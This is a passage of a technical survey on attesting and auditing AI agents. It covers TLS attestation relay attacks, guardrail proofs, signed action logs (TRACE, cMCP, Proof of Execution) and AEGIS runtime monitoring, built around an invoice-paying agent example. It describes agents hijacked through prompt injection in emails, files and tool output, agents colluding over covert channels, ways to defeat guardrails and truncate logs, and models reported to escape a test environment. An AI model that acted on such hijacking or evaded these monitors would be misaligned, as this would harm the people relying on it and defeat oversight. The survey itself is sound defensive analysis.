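The main dispute is whether attestation should happen before, during or after the handshake. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026), an individual IETF draft, compares the three options. Sheffer et al. (2026) propose TLS extensions that carry evidence during the handshake in *Attestation in TLS/DTLS*. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that this approach alone may never firmly tie the evidence to the data the application later sends.

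An analysis using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, covered seven values that a quote could contain: a nonce from the TLS handshake, a separate attestation nonce, the server's public key, a value called the early exporter, and three combinations of these. None of the seven prevented a relay.

This result seems to contradict *TEE Anchor*, which considers only a bare nonce weak and treats a quote containing session-specific data, such as the server's certificate, as robust. The difference is whether the attacker has the server's private key. According to Sardar's slides, the server's public key gives no protection if anyone other than the agent has access to the private key, for instance because someone installed it from outside or a bug leaked it. In the invoice example, an altered machine with the private key for 08 could present 08 to the bank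 and pass the check.

Sardar and colleagues add that a machine with a poor source of random numbers might generate a private key that others can guess. They cite some AMD processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success, although they accept that this does not show that any particular attestation product has been compromised.

The researchers recommend sending evidence after the handshake. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, their message to the IETF's TLS mailing list, describes evidence as open to relays unless exporters tie it to the connection. An exporter is a value that both ends can derive from the connection's secrets. After the handshake, the altered machine's connections to the bank and to the approved machine have different shared secrets, so their exporter values differ even with a stolen signing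 key.

The flaw has affected real products. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), a public vulnerability record, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI on confidential machines, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Its severity rating of 7.5 out of 10 assumes a difficult attack by someone with some access to the machine. Sardar and colleagues list 14 published advisories, three of them for the same Cocos flaw. By their account, one vendor, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026, while Edgeless Systems' Contrast and an AI service from Meta remain vulnerable. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* identifies the Meta service as Private Processing, built for WhatsApp.

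Sardar and colleagues are campaigning against the designs they analyse, and most of the advisories credit at least one of these researchers. However, they report that the research conference ESORICS has accepted the underlying analysis after peer review, that vendors have acknowledged flaws, and that other IETF participants have reproduced the results. This evidence does not show that every attested connection is broken, since the seven values do not include TLSLatch's key share.

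*PRA-TLS* (2026) supports its design with a formal analysis. It models a malicious client application that forwards an attestation request to another legitimate machine and presents the answer as its own, and it shows that this relay cannot succeed in the model. It also shows that whenever the protected application starts work after a successful attestation, the nonce, the evidence and both verification steps came earlier in the same session, in the right order. These results apply only to the modeled protocol and to an attacker with the modeled powers.

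Sending evidence after the handshake creates a different problem, because the encrypted connection opens before anyone has checked the machine. In the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection before the attestation result arrives. He could not see how formal analysis would settle this. If the bank's software processed a payment order as soon as the connection opened, a correct refusal a second later would come too late. TLSLatch deals with this on the client's side by holding outgoing traffic, and the bank would need to hold incoming orders in a similar way.

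### Between the check and the payment

Even if the bank waits for the result, the agent may change afterwards. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Suppose the bank checks the invoice agent at 2:00 p.m. and the agent sends a payment order at 2:09. In those nine minutes, the developer could enable a new tool or raise the payment limit, and the 2:00 p.m. quote would not show it. A fraudulent email could also hijack the agent without changing any measured file.

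More frequent checks shorten the gap. If the bank asks for evidence every ten minutes, a change can go unnoticed for up to ten minutes. If it asks before each payment, as Mihalcea's draft suggests, the gap may be less than a second. According to the draft, this evidence should cover the agent's enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions, and not need a new handshake each time. Ideally, the evidence would show that any change followed a policy the bank accepts, but the draft states that no known system currently guarantees this.

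Coding agents have already had flaws of this kind. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before running its code, but versions before 1.0.111 could run some of that code before the user answered. Of the 39 papers on execution security that Rashidi reviewed, only two were mainly about time-of-check to time-of-use problems.

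Another approach is to have the measured program sign each result as it produces it. The bank would then check the payment order itself, and a later change to the agent could not alter an order the program had already signed.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: a signature for each response

Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues, takes this approach. It aims to let users confirm that an agent ran a particular guardrail without requiring the developer to reveal the agent. The system divides the software into a public part and a private part, and the hardware measures only the public part.

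1. The developer starts a protected Nitro Enclave containing a public wrapper program, f. The wrapper includes the guardrail and its settings. AWS's system hashes it as it loads, which gives the measurement m.
2. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, including its prompt, as a secret input s.
3. A user sends a message x. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the guardrail to its inputs, outputs and tool calls, and produces the response r = f(x, s).
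4. The wrapper calculates d = Hash(x, r) and requests a signed document that contains both m and d.
5. The user receives r and the document.

The user then makes three checks, all of which work offline. The document's signature must trace back to AWS's root key. The measurement m must equal the value that the user, or someone the user trusts, calculated from the published source code. The hash of the message sent and the response received must equal d.

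The value d can be trusted because the code that calculates it is public. A developer who changed the wrapper to sign a response that bypassed the guardrail would also change m.

For the invoice agent, x could be the invoice and r the payment order. If an altered machine relayed the order, it could not change the amount or payee without changing the hash. It could still read both, because d does not keep the message secret. Jin and colleagues accept this, since the developer normally handles the conversation anyway. Because d alone does not prevent a replay, the bank would also need a nonce or a unique invoice number in x. Otherwise, it might pay the same signed order twice.

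#### The version on Telegram

The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf, and ran the agent as a Telegram bot. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw could reach a model only through a local relay program, which applied the guardrail and passed approved requests to GPT-5.1 outside. When the agent decided to offer proof, it sent its intended response to an attestation program. The user could then type a command to get the full attestation document, which the relay program attached directly so that the language model could not rewrite it.

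The Telegram version leaves x out of the hash, so d = Hash(r). A valid document then shows that the guarded agent produced the response, but not which question it answered. If the invoice agent replied "Approved" to one invoice, the developer could attach the same reply and document to another. The proof would be useful only if each response repeated the invoice number, payee and amount.

The content guardrail in the tests also depended on an outside service. The wrapper used the company OpenRouter to reach Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. As with the agent's main model, the user has to trust the service to answer correctly. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper could accept only a specific certificate from the service, to prove that it contacted the right one.

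#### Tampering, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering.

| Change | What the user's check found | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| One line of the guardrail's code | m did not match | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the signed document | The signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | The hash did not match d | 100 of 100 |

These tests show only that the implementation works. Any correct use of hashes and signatures should detect such changes every time, so the perfect scores are little evidence of how well the system would resist a determined attacker. Such an attacker would leave the code and the document unchanged and look for a response that the genuine guardrail lets through, or for a bug in the wrapper. The researchers did not test either attack.

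The enclave slowed both the guardrails and the agent by 25 to 38%. With Llama Guard 3, for example, the average safety check rose from 421 to 547 milliseconds and the average response from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. These percentages are approximate because the times varied widely between messages. Each signed document took another 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. An agent that pays invoices could easily work with this delay on every payment.

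The hourly price was 18.5 times as high, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104, or about $138 instead of $7.50 for a 30-day month. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the guardrail's entire software environment in memory. The multiple is large partly because the comparison was with one of the cheapest ordinary machines that could run OpenClaw. A company already paying for a larger server would see a smaller increase.

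### Proof of execution and proof of safety

A valid document proves that the guardrail ran, even when the guardrail gives the wrong answer. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user conversations with a chatbot, Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.54 for unsafe content, so it missed 46 of every 100 unsafe examples. Its precision was 0.59, so 41 of every 100 examples it flagged were safe. A second guardrail, Loki, checks factual claims by searching the web. It found 81% of the false answers in its test, but 29% of the answers it marked as false were true.

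A dishonest developer can deliberately make matters worse. The guardrail's code has to be public so that users can calculate m, which lets the developer run a private copy, try thousands of wordings, and keep those that the guardrail accepts. The developer can then put these wordings into the private agent, where users cannot see them and the hardware does not measure them. From then on, every harmful response comes with a genuine proof. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers in this way.

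The private agent might also attack the wrapper. If it can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it may be able to switch the guardrail off after the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only text, such as prompts, and not executable code. This would remove an easy way to attack the wrapper, if the wrapper has no other bugs, but the developer could still write a prompt that deceives the guardrail.

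Their broader remedy is for users to demand proof that a "best-practice" guardrail and wrapper are in use. Researchers and users would identify these by testing candidates on shared benchmarks and trying to break them. Most users would follow this collective judgement, since few can assess a guardrail by reading its code.

This would help against a developer who picks a guardrail that does almost nothing, and it would let users compare agents on the same basis. A developer could still study the guardrail to find wording that defeats it. If thousands of agents use the same public guardrail, that wording is useful to every dishonest developer, and it may keep working until the maintainers release a new version and users stop accepting the old one. Benchmarks may not reveal the weakness, because a score on ordinary conversations does not measure how well the guardrail resists someone who has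 had unlimited private attempts to defeat it.

Keeping the guardrail secret would make it harder to study. An auditor could inspect it and publish only its measurement, but users would have to trust the auditor. Jin and colleagues designed the system to avoid this because they doubt that any auditor would be trusted across every platform. A developer could also learn a lot about the secret guardrail by sending it messages and watching which ones it blocks.

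The remedy would probably work better for simple rules than for classifiers like Llama Guard 3. A correctly written program that enforces a €20,000 limit will reject a €90,000 payment however the request is worded. If the invoice agent's wrapper enforced that limit on every payment, reading the code would not help the developer exceed it in a single payment. The developer could still split a large payment into several small ones, unless the rule also counted the total.

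## Signed records of what an agent did

Proof-of-Guardrail signs one response at a time. If the invoice agent splits a €90,000 payment into five payments of €18,000, each payment order can carry a valid signature, and only a record of all five shows the split. An auditor who investigates a loss months later needs the same kind of record. The developer may have a log, but whoever runs the machine can usually edit an ordinary log.

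A log is authentic if nobody has changed it since the recording program wrote it. It is complete if it contains every action the agent took, and true if those actions had the effects described in the entries. A log can have all three properties and still record actions the agent should not have taken. Hashes and signatures mostly help with authenticity. Checking the rest requires knowing who holds the agent's credentials, what outside parties report, and which rules the agent works under.

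### A log with four entries

Suppose the invoice agent reads a fraudulent email, saves a new account number for a supplier, pays €18,400 to that account, and pays the same invoice again. The recording program records these four actions as entries in a hash chain, using the same rule as the registers that measure software at start-up, so each link depends on all the entries before it.

The table uses the toy hash function that keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. It shows the genuine log and three attempts by the developer to hide something: changing the account number in entry 3, deleting entry 2, and cutting off entry 4.

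| Entry | Its hash | Genuine log | Entry 3 altered | Entry 2 deleted | Entry 4 cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read an emailed invoice | 12 | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| 2. Saved a new account number | 55 | 1255 → 91 | 1255 → 91 | – | 1255 → 91 |
| 3. Paid €18,400 to that account | 36, or 71 if altered | 9136 → 18 | 9171 → 53 | 1236 → 72 | 9136 → 18 |
| 4. Paid the same invoice again | 83 | 1883 → 40 | 5383 → 48 | 7283 → 08 | – |

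An auditor who knows that the genuine log ends in 40 will detect all three changes, because the altered logs end in 48, 08 and 18. But if the developer supplies both the log and its final link, they can alter an entry, recalculate the chain and hand over 48 as the final link.

A signature on the final link prevents this only if the developer lacks the signing key. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), the documentation for a program that records agents' tool calls, notes that anyone who holds a software signing key can rebuild a valid log afterwards. The recording program should therefore run inside a TEE, create its key there and tie the matching public key to a quote.

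### Cutting off the end

A shortened log is harder to detect because it is identical to an earlier state of the genuine log. If the TEE signs the latest link after every entry, the developer has a valid signature on 18, the last link before the duplicate payment. They can give the auditor the first three entries with this signature, and every check will succeed, however strong the hash function is.

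The auditor has to learn from another source that the log continued. A signed closing statement with the number of entries would be enough if the auditor expects one, but a malicious host could switch the machine off before the TEE signs the statement, then blame a crash.

Another remedy is a transparency log, a list kept by an organisation other than the developer, which outsiders can check for removed or altered entries. The recording program sends its signed links to this list. Once the TEE has published link 40, the developer can no longer present link 18 as the last one. The list's operator usually arranges the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. A few of these hashes are enough to prove that the list contains a particular entry.

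A transparency log also makes it harder to show the bank three entries and the company four. An individual IETF draft on records of agents' actions calls this property non-equivocation and relies on the SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) architecture to provide it. In practice, someone has to compare the versions of the list of entries that different parties receive. The IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a draft for signed records of agents' conversations, also builds on SCITT. One of its goals is to help auditors find unauthorised tool calls and contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its actions.

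Publication protects only the entries that reach the outside list. A malicious host controls the network and could block the message about the duplicate payment, so the published log would end at 18 for everyone. To prevent this, the program that sends payments could wait for a receipt from the transparency log before sending each one. Payments would then stop whenever the log was unavailable.

### TRACE: a common format for the records

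In August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, had contributed a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's description of the first draft, includes an example Trust Record describing an agent that processes payments.

| Part of the record | Content in the example | Related standard |
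|---|---|---|
| Subject | The agent's name | SPIFFE, for identifying running software |
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX, for listing components |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and the software's measurement | – |
| Policy | Hash and version of the rules, and whether the system enforces them | – |
| Data class | "Confidential" | – |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls and their number, three | MCP, and A2A for messages between agents |
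| Build provenance | The system that built the software, and a hash | SLSA, for tracing how software was built |
| Appraisal | The verifier and its verdict, "affirming" | EAR, for attestation results |
| Transparency | The address of an entry in an outside log | SCITT |
| Confirmation key | A public key | – |

The whole record is contained in an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), an IETF format for signed statements about a device or program. For the verifier's result, TRACE refers to a draft by Hardjono, Fossati and Scarlata (2026), *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*. The draft defines a common format for results across different kinds of hardware and verifiers, so a bank could apply one policy to all of them.

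AgenTrust states that each field is independently verifiable, but the evidence behind the fields varies. The processor can attest to the measurement, and a program inside the TEE can count tool calls. Neither can show that the data was correctly labeled "confidential". The example also includes a hash of the weights for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not distribute these weights, so the agent's machine could not have calculated the hash. Anthropic would have to supply it, and even then it would not prove which model Anthropic's service ran.

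#### cMCP: recording at the boundary with the tools

TRACE's first implementation, cMCP, is a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to AgenTrust, it works as follows on a machine with a TEE.

1. At start-up, the gateway measures its own code, rules and settings, and ties the result to the hardware's attestation report.
2. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway instead of to the tool.
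3. The gateway checks the call against the rules and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it. It then adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a TRACE record that includes the chain's first and last links and its length. The signing key never leaves the TEE.

An auditor who has the record can use the length to detect entries missing from the end of the log. But the developer could withhold the record of an entire session. Without publication in a transparency log, an auditor needs some other way to find out that the session took place. Siddique (2026), who leads TRACE at OPAQUE, described such publication as still in progress in July in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*.

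The gateway produces one record per session by default, although an operator can choose one per call. With the default, the bank would receive the record after the payments had gone out, too late to refuse them. The record's summary of each call contains the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, but not the payee or amount. In the four-entry example, the auditor would see two permitted payment calls but would need more detailed entries to discover that both were for the same invoice.

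A record can also have a valid signature and prove very little. In advisory mode, cMCP logs calls that break the rules but lets them proceed. In silent mode, it evaluates the rules without blocking or logging anything. It also has a software mode for computers without a TEE, which produces a signed record with no hardware evidence. An auditor therefore has to check the enforcement mode and the platform as well as the signature.

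#### Backers, downloads and tests

The Linux Foundation lists TRACE's developers as AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research organisation in Abu Dhabi. They have the expertise to build it, but AMD and Intel also sell the processors that produce the evidence. Siddique proposes that the format stay open while companies charge for vouching for the evidence. He acknowledges that this would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

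The Linux Foundation will govern the specification. The foundation and OPAQUE (2026) originally announced that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work, but both later removed the coalition from their statements. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) had repeated the original claim and corrected its article after learning of the change. The correction does not name another host.

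Both announcements also report about 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. This figure is not evidence of security, because automated systems may download a package every time they rebuild a program, and anyone can run cMCP in software mode without producing hardware evidence.

In a more relevant test, the project checked its verifier against a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel quote from Google's. According to Siddique, both checks succeeded. They show that the verifier can process real evidence from these two platforms, but they do not test whether an attacker could compromise or avoid the gateway. Siddique describes cMCP as a developer preview and states that its guarantees assume the attacker does not physically possess the machine.

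### Proof of Execution: linking permission to effect

TRACE describes the environment and summarises the calls. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, propose a more detailed object that an auditor can use to trace each action back to a permission:

x = (C, T, R)

C is a contract that specifies who authorised the work, what the agent may do, which policy applies and for how long. T is the trace, a hash-chained record of signed events. R is the replay context, which contains what an auditor needs to run the task again: software versions, hashes of the model and memory, random seeds, and external inputs.

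The work is divided among separate programs. A planner, which includes the language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies them. An effector carries out the allowed actions, and a recorder seals every event into the trace. In the invoice agent, only the effector would hold the key to the bank's payment interface, so the model could propose a payment but not make one.

A validator first checks that the object is well formed, for example that its events are in a consistent order and each refers to a known contract. It then checks five rules, which Rhodes and Kang call invariants.

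- **I1:** The trace begins with a signed permission under a contract that is in force, and every action with an effect follows from that permission.
- **I2:** The gateway approved each of these actions beforehand, and its approval covers the action.
- **I3:** After a denial, no later event on the same branch has an effect.
- **I4:** The hash chain, the recorder's signatures and the order of events are intact.
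- **I5a:** The replay information matches the hash stored with each event.

I3 would fail if the trace showed the effector making a €90,000 payment that the gateway had refused, and I2 would fail if the effector made a payment that the gateway had never evaluated. If all the checks pass, the system can issue an Execution Attestation Certificate, which is a signature over the contract's identifier, the trace's root and a hash of the replay context. Another program could require this certificate before starting the next task.

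For replay, Rhodes and Kang assume that the same inputs always produce the same next step, which is often untrue of language models. The operator would therefore have to record the model's outputs or control every source of randomness. A replay also uses the stored purchase order, so it cannot show whether the order was correct.

#### What the proof assumes

The invariants concern only events in the trace, so an unrecorded payment would not violate any of them. Rhodes and Kang therefore require the effector to send the event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement before making a lasting change. If nothing else can make such changes, every payment will have an entry. But a developer who keeps a copy of the bank key on a laptop can make a payment that never appears in the trace.

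Rhodes and Kang include this possibility in their main security result. For an attacker with realistic computing power, the chance of producing a record that passes validation but violates one of the system's guarantees is at most:

negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes, which is negligible with long enough keys. The others are the chances that an action escapes the trace, that the replay information omits an input, and that the recorder's clock goes backwards. Rhodes and Kang do not estimate these three because the chances depend on how well an operator manages credentials, software and clocks. For the invoice agent, ε_tc could be close to zero or quite large, and the bank cannot tell which from the formula.

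The result also assumes that nobody has compromised the keys of the gateway and recorder. Rhodes and Kang do not require a TEE, and ran their prototype on an ordinary desktop processor. A dishonest developer who ran both programs on an unprotected machine would have both keys and could invent an entire valid trace. Running the gateway and recorder inside an attested TEE would prevent this, as long as the TEE was not compromised and the auditor had checked their code.

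#### Tests of the prototype

Rhodes and Kang tested four kinds of tampering, with 10,000 trials each: bypassing the gateway, replacing contents, reordering events and deleting events. The validator rejected every altered trace and accepted every unaltered one. They write that the numbers "confirm the mechanism, not a security property".

The bypass in the test was easier to detect than a real one would be. The injected action appeared in the trace without a valid approval, so the validator could reject it. A thief using a stolen bank key would leave no event in the trace. Rhodes and Kang leave more realistic attacks to a later paper. They also explain that the validator caught deletions because these broke links in the chain, whereas cutting off the end of a trace breaks no link.

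The checks added only about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which was 66% of a very short task but 4.4% of a batch of 50 parallel tasks. A trace of eight events took about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, excluding stored inputs such as documents and tool responses, which could increase the size ten to a hundred times.

### Missing, false and unwise actions

The two designs protect authenticity in similar ways but differ in how they approach completeness.

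| Property | TRACE with cMCP | Proof of Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Yes, if the TEE protects the gateway and its key | Yes, if the gateway's and recorder's keys stay secret |
| Complete | Only for calls that pass through the gateway, and only if the developer hands over every session | Yes, if only the effector can make changes and it always waits for the recorder |
| True of the outside world | Not established | Not established |
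| Ought to have been taken | Shows only what the loaded rules allowed, and only if the gateway enforced them | Shows only what the contract allowed |

Completeness depends mainly on every action passing through the recording point. If the invoice agent's harness has its own copy of the bank key, a hijacked agent can call the bank directly. The gateway's log will be authentic but will omit the payment. AgenTrust lists an experimental Linux sandbox for confining the agent, with tests of attempts to bypass it. The bank could also accept orders only from a key that the gateway created inside its TEE. A direct call from the harness would then fail because the harness would not have that key.

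As a reason for adopting TRACE, OPAQUE cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to OPAQUE, the models found an unexpected path out of their test environment. A gateway would have recorded what they did there only if that path ran through the gateway. OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, claims that the industry can prove what AI models and agents "actually did". Siddique describes the records more narrowly, as covering the tools the agent called through the gateway, the policy decision on each call, and the policy the gateway had loaded.

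An entry may also be authentic but misleading about the outside world. The gateway can accurately record a false answer from the purchase-order database. Siddique plans to extend attestation to the tool's side of the call, which would identify the database's software but not prove that the order is real. In Proof of Execution, the recorder seals the entry before the effector acts. If the machine crashes in between, the trace will contain a payment that never took place. The auditor would have to compare the trace with the bank's statement, or ask the bank for a signed receipt for each payment.

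Even a true record of a permitted payment doesn't show that the agent should have made it. Both payments in the four-entry example went to a fraudster, but a simple €20,000 limit would have allowed them. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the records of that harm will still be valid. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a similar problem in the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Siddique also created. The toolkit can block a forbidden tool call, but it doesn't detect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning or a series of permitted actions that together cause harm. Five payments of €18,000 could each pass such a check, and an auditor would find the pattern only by reading the log afterwards.

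## Checking an agent's actions against a policy as it runs

A program can stop the fifth payment of €18,000 only if it compares the agent's actions with a policy while the agent runs. For more than 20 years, researchers have tried to attest behaviour as well as files, mostly for conventional programs, and some of their methods do not work for language models.

### From attesting files to attesting behaviour

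Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, objected that the signed hash used in ordinary attestation shows only which file is running, while a relying party wants to know whether the program follows a security policy. The party has to trust the vendor about how the file behaves. Updates also make hashes hard to manage. If users can install any combination of ten patches, the program has 1,024 legitimate versions, each with its own hash.

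Their alternative was a trusted virtual machine, a program that runs other programs written in a portable format, as the Java virtual machine does. It is different from a confidential virtual machine. Conventional attestation covers everything up to and including the trusted virtual machine. The relying party then asks it to check or enforce some property of the application, such as using a restricted interface that rules out arbitrary network connections. Any program with the required property can pass, whoever wrote it. If only some of the properties hold, the relying party can trust the application less instead of rejecting it.

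A later method, control-flow attestation, records the route execution takes through a program. It is meant to catch attacks that exploit a memory bug to make a program run its own instructions in the wrong order. These attacks change no files, so the program's hash is still correct. *C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) divides a program into blocks that each end in a branch. A protected component extends a hash chain each time execution leaves a block, using the same rule a machine uses to measure its software at start-up.

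Suppose the invoice agent's harness has three blocks of payment code. Block 10 reads the order, block 20 asks a manager to approve it, and block 30 sends it. With the toy hash function (the remainder after dividing by 97), the correct route gives 0010 → 10, 1020 → 50 and 5030 → 83. An attacker who jumps from block 10 to block 30 produces 1030 → 60. The verifier rejects 60 because it isn't one of the permitted values it calculated in advance.

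This calculation is practical only for small programs. Abera and colleagues tested theirs on a syringe pump controller with about 13,000 instructions. They had to treat each loop as a separate program, because otherwise every extra repetition would have added another valid hash. Mapping all the permitted routes through a complex program remains an open problem. *SoK*, a survey of these methods (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), reports that many systems for enforcing control flow therefore use an approximate map, which permits some routes that the program should never take.

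Control-flow attestation also misses attacks that change only data. Abera and colleagues give the example of a program that reads from a buffer and sends the contents over a network. An attacker who points the program to a private key instead can make it send the key without changing its control flow, so the hash chain will still be correct. Abera and colleagues placed such attacks outside the scope of their work.

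### Why control flow says little about a language model

A hijacked language model resembles that excluded case. The model produces each token (a word or part of a word) by combining the numbers that represent its input with its weights, layer after layer, so the processor executes much the same instructions whether the output is the supplier's account number or a fraudster's.

*Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) observed that neural networks access memory mostly in ways that do not depend on the input. By watching the exceptions, the researchers could identify, 97% of the time, which handwritten digit a small network was classifying. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that more of the accesses depend on the input when a serving system skips inactive neurons to save work. But to use these patterns for attestation, a verifier would need to know which ones correspond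 to harmful output, and nobody has such a reference list.

Forough and colleagues trace the difficulty to the model's role. An ordinary service keeps data separate from the fixed code that controls its actions, whereas an agent's actions depend on how its model responds to whatever text it has processed. A malicious document can therefore redirect the agent's tool calls without defeating any authentication.

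Control-flow attestation might still reveal that an attacker had exploited a bug in the harness to skip a policy check. Checking the model requires looking at the agent's actions instead: the files it opens, the programs it starts and the machines it contacts.

### AEGIS: a policy for each job on a shared supercomputer

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues built to guard against hijacked AI agents on scientific computing clusters, checks an agent's actions against a policy as it runs. An agent on a cluster runs with a researcher's credentials, so it can reach every project that the researcher can. The cluster's network monitors cannot read the encrypted messages it exchanges with a model service. An outsider can plant instructions in many places, including data files in shared storage and temporary folders that several users' jobs can read.

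AEGIS works in five steps.

1. Each agent receives a signed policy profile. This lists the files, network destinations and tools that the agent may use, limits its running time, memory and data volume, and states whether it may share data with other agents. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster, so that an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
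2. On each machine, small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel report six kinds of system call, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. The six cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to another machine, sending data, and starting a program.
3. Every second, by default, a collector on the machine signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier. The bundle contains the agent's file accesses, the amounts of data it has moved and a hash of its process's state. The verifier also issues random challenges to prevent late reporting.
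4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It returns one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical violation, and records the verdict in a hash-chained log.
5. A containment program acts on the verdict through Slurm. It slows the agent after a minor violation, withdraws its access to shared files after a moderate one, and suspends the job after a severe one. After a critical violation, it ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials.

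The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it within a set time, the verifier raises an alert about a possible covert channel. This check is meant to catch attacks in which one hijacked agent copies secret data to a shared folder and a second agent sends it out. Either agent might look harmless if the verifier examined it alone.

Users can write a profile by hand, start from a template, or have a language model derive one from a description of the task. A profile for the invoice agent might let it read the mailbox and purchase orders, connect only to the bank and the model service, and send at most a few megabytes an hour, but not start other programs.

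#### Four attacks and twelve detections

Li and colleagues ran each of four kinds of attack three times on a single 256-core server. AEGIS detected every attack in the first bundle after the attack began. The table gives the medians.

| Attack | How it worked | Rules it broke | Delay | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through shared files | Instructions in a poisoned data file | Forbidden file, unapproved destination | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
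| Through a shared machine | Instructions that another user's job left in a temporary folder | Network policy | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Through a tool | Instructions in a compromised tool's output | Sensitive file, limits on outgoing data | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One agent staged the data and another sent it | Forbidden file, covert channel | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The delays are similar because the researchers launched each attack about halfway through a one-second reporting window. The delay fell to about 50 milliseconds with bundles every 100 milliseconds and rose to 5 seconds with bundles every 10 seconds. At the default setting, an attack that began just after a bundle would go undetected for almost a second.

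Shortening the interval added little processor load in these tests. The verifier used 0.039% of the processor's time at one-second intervals and 0.44% at 100-millisecond intervals. Monitoring in the kernel added more overhead, making it 24% slower to open a file and 28% slower to read one. Those slowdowns come from programs that only opened or read files, so a normal job would slow down less.

Li and colleagues then replayed the attacks in a controlled test program and compared AEGIS with four simpler defences. A network monitor that looks for leaked data, an audit of file accesses and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks. Software that analysed each agent separately detected none. They chose the attacks and set up the alternatives themselves, so the comparison is weak evidence about commercial products, but it supports their argument that a defence needs to combine information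 about files, networks and other agents.

An ablation test switched off four mechanisms one at a time: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, correlation between agents, and a layer that searches for known injection text. Each removal let one of the four attacks through. A policy that only restricted file paths, with none of these mechanisms, detected no attacks.

To check for false alarms, Li and colleagues ran six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total, and AEGIS raised no alerts. Two of the agents had permission to share files, and another came close to its limit on outgoing data. The researchers caution that this does not rule out false alarms. Even if the 42 actions were a random sample of normal work, the result would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions a day would cause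 about 14 false alarms a day, and some of them might suspend its job.

### What AEGIS has to trust

The signed bundles are reliable only if the software that produces and checks them is. Li and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the kernel, the collector on each machine, the cluster's scheduler or the verifier's signing keys. An attacker with full control of the machine could hide system calls from the monitoring programs or report harmless ones that never happened. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that monitoring from the kernel is harder to defeat than monitoring from an ordinary program.

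AEGIS does not use a TEE, and adding one would not remove these assumptions. If each machine ran as a confidential virtual machine, a quote could show that the approved kernel and collector had started, but not whether someone had since exploited a bug in the kernel. The scheduler and the verifier run elsewhere, so they would need their own protection and attestation.

The assumptions are fairly reasonable for a supercomputer. The research centre owns the machines, runs the scheduler and wants to catch hijacked agents, so it has no reason to falsify the evidence. They are less reasonable for the invoice agent, because the bank may not trust the agent's developer or cloud provider. If the developer wrote the profile and ran the verifier, a verdict of "compliant" would give the bank little more than the developer's own word. The bank would have to set the policy itself or rely on an independent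 party, and would also need evidence that the developer could not alter the collector.

### Detection after the act

AEGIS reports a forbidden action after the agent has taken it. In the tests, the agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, but these amounts depend on what the researchers' attacks tried to steal. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, an agent could send 62.5 megabytes in half a second. Even a 50-byte leak can be serious, since a 256-bit encryption key is only 32 bytes long.

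A payment order is also small, so if a hijacked invoice agent sent money to an unapproved bank, the first order would go out before AEGIS could suspend the agent. AEGIS could still suspend it before it made many more payments. The half-second covers only detection, and Li and colleagues don't measure how long Slurm then takes to suspend the job or revoke its credentials.

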